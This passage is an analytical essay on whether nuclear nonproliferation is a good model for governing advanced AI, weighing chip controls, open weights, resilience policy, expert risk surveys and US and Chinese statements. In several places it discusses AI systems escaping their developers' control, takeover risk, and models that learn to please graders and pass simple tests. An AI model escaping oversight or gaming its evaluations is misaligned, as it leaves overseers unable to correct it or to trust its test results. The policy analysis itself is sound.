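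| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Yes, for training the largest models |
| Holders | Nine states | A small group of leading companies, plus anyone who downloads an open model | Only at the frontier |
| Civilian use | Reactors, mostly with fuel too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same model can write useful software and malware | Poorly |
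| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the file | No |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure and seal material | Inspectors can count chips, but it is harder to see what they compute | Partly |
| Defence | Almost none against a large attack | Software fixes, DNA screening and vaccines; unclear against a superintelligence | Not for most misuse |
| Where the danger lies | Mainly in use | In use if people misuse it, but possibly in making it at all if they lose control | Only for misuse |

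The comparison works best for chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, while physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today and that number falls to a third of its previous level each year, about 400 chips would be enough after five years, even if chips did not improve.

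Helen Toner bases her objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this difference. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land are enough and inspectors have to watch anyone who has one. She says that an AI ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls can therefore slow the spread of the most advanced models, but they can't permanently stop terrorists from getting a given ability, such as help with making smallpox.

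Copying has further weakened the parallel with nuclear weapons. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese overview of AI and its governance, describes three strong Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a terrorist would need about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A laptop doesn't have that much memory, but the chips are easy to rent. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 language models in China. Most are presumably nowhere near the frontier, but the number gives some idea of how many organisations inspectors might have to watch.

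Chemical and biological weapons are better comparisons on some of these points. Many of the chemicals used to make pesticides can also be used to make weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring declarations and inspections of industry. A virus, like a model, can be copied by anyone with one sample and the right equipment. But the biological parallel is discouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

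Inspection might work better for AI than for biology, because a frontier data centre is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest chips that verify their own location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. But inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work on the same machines, without learning the owner's secrets.

The last row of the table matters most for policy. A nuclear weapon in a silo is dangerous mainly because someone might launch it, so a state can own one for decades and be deterred from using it. If a superintelligence might escape its makers' control, deterring its use would come too late. States would have to prevent its construction, which is harder to justify when nobody has demonstrated the danger.

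### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most thorough case against treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons. They expect AI to change society gradually and people to remain in control of it. For non-military AI, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. States raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a reactor accident mainly hurts the country where it happens. They expect that a country that is careless with AI would also suffer most of the consequences itself.

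This is the weakest part of their argument. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe, and the victim of OpenAI's July 2026 break-in was another company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation is stronger. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost is small for a state and falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. They also think successful controls would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a model leaked anyway, nobody would have prepared for it.

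They prefer resilience, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and easier to recover from. Filters on incoming email, for example, work better against phishing than trying to build a model that refuses to write deceptive messages, because the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud. They consider AI-assisted bioterrorism no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. That underrates recent models, judging by Anthropic's decision to treat its own as able to help people with basic technical training make these weapons. Resilience still makes sense, though, because a supplier that refuses to sell dangerous DNA stops attackers regardless of how much they know.

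In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the nuclear comparison in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified unusual government powers. They answered that nuclear controls had required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a bottleneck that is hard to get around. They argued that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to restrict dangerous capabilities for longer would need power over which models companies may release, and might want the same power over the next dangerous technology.

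Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every control. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Toner agrees, and calls the time between the first dangerous model and its cheap copies an "adaptation buffer". Project Glasswing used such a buffer to find and fix software flaws. But someone still has to install the fixes, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) also wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

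For misuse of existing weapons and software flaws, this seems a better policy than permanent nonproliferation. Superintelligence is a harder case, because a society can't recover from extinction. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a lead of a few months, which looks unimportant now, could become insurmountable once AI automates research. Toner excludes the risk of an AI takeover from her argument for a similar reason, saying that people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves.

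Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail simpler tests long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits that expectation. But a model that has learned to please its grader, like those Højmark and colleagues studied, might still pass the simpler tests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way, though it accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway.

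The two sides can't easily compromise, because a policy that reduces one risk can increase the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because these spread defensive tools and prevent a concentration of power, but they acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who fears superintelligence more than concentrated power will want to restrict open models, and no experiment has yet settled which fear is better founded.

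### Whether weapons distract from other harms

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers' focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets. Those uses endanger civilians' lives now. Limiting training computation or banning open weights does nothing about a commercial model that an army has already bought, or about the personal data in it, which an adversary could use to find people.

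Events have strengthened the objection. Zhou cites foreign media reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. If that use was lawful, California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it. This doesn't mean officials should worry less about engineered viruses, since governments can address both risks. The objection is strongest when work on one risk crowds out work on the other, for example when all the money for testing models goes to biology.

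Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press become far more important than the risk of a catastrophe that might kill millions.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare such risks directly. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how much harm each of 24 risks might do over the next five years.

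They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

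This result only partly supports each side. The experts ranked weapons near the top, so they evidently didn't regard them as a distraction. But they put false information in the same group, and they thought substantial risks from both inequality and weapons would remain even with safeguards. "Weapons and cyberattacks" also combines engineered viruses with malware and autonomous weapons, so the result doesn't show which of these worried them.

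The experts' ranking of the risks is probably more useful than their percentages, which are hard to believe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six had 5%, and all were independent, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be about 89%. The risks overlap, so the experts needn't have believed the total was that high. The definition of catastrophe also made high answers easier, because it included more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the American regulators' value of about $10 million a death, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that the death and financial thresholds may not be equivalent and that the figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

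### Other ways to sort the same risks

A classification matters partly because it suggests who should act. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND divided the national security problems of artificial general intelligence into five:

1. sudden "wonder weapons" that give one state a decisive advantage;
2. broad shifts in economic and military power;
3. non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction;
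4. AI systems that act with an agency of their own;
5. instability between states as they race or fear falling behind.

The third of these problems is Gladstone's WMD-enabling category, and the fourth is loss of control. The fifth has no clear place in Gladstone's scheme, although a strike on a data centre could kill people even if superintelligence is impossible. An official with this list would notice that MAIM is meant to reduce the first problem but could worsen the fifth, which an official with only a list of weapons might miss.

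*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. The most useful are whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether the AI succeeds or malfunctions. The paper then traces a path from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Each step suggests its own countermeasure, such as testing the model, screening DNA orders, or stockpiling medicine.

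This separates cases that the term "WMD-like" groups together. A terrorist with a virus might kill as many people as an AI system that escapes its developer, but vetting customers helps only against the terrorist. Some of Chin's labels are questionable, though. He classes the reach of CBRN harm as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, but most victims of such an attack would be bystanders.

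The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing book linked to a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, uses an older scheme from security analysis that divides risk into threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (how bad the result would be). For a power grid, controls on models reduce the threat, better software reduces the vulnerability, and spare transformers reduce the consequence. The nuclear comparison draws attention mostly to the threat, because little can be done about vulnerability or consequence once a bomb goes off.

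In their book, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim say AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology, largely in private hands, whose risks arise from the institutions that use it. They also suggest asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether it would arrive in time. Both questions are worth putting to Hendrycks and Narayanan.

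### How governments use the comparison

Governments have borrowed selectively from nuclear history. When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. That comparison encourages a race, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors use nuclear history to argue against one. American export controls on chips are closer to nonproliferation, but they offer China nothing like the bargain that made the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable to most states. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

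In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing accuses unnamed countries of splitting the industry with unilateral export controls and says this has made it harder to cooperate on military AI. But Qing also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with its own goals and even threaten human survival.

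*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Only five months earlier, a contributor to its sister journal Hongqi Wengao had described AI as a tool of production in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), and had called the panic about machines replacing people a popular misconception.

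The *Qiushi* warning is about loss of control, so it doesn't depend on calling AI a weapon. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), says AI is unlike any existing technology and that there is no mature governance model to copy. It recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, in which states start with threats and hope these will lead to inspections.

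Trump said on 20 November that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made the narrower statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has published details of the new guardrails, and a promise about military decisions would not limit what either country's companies may build.
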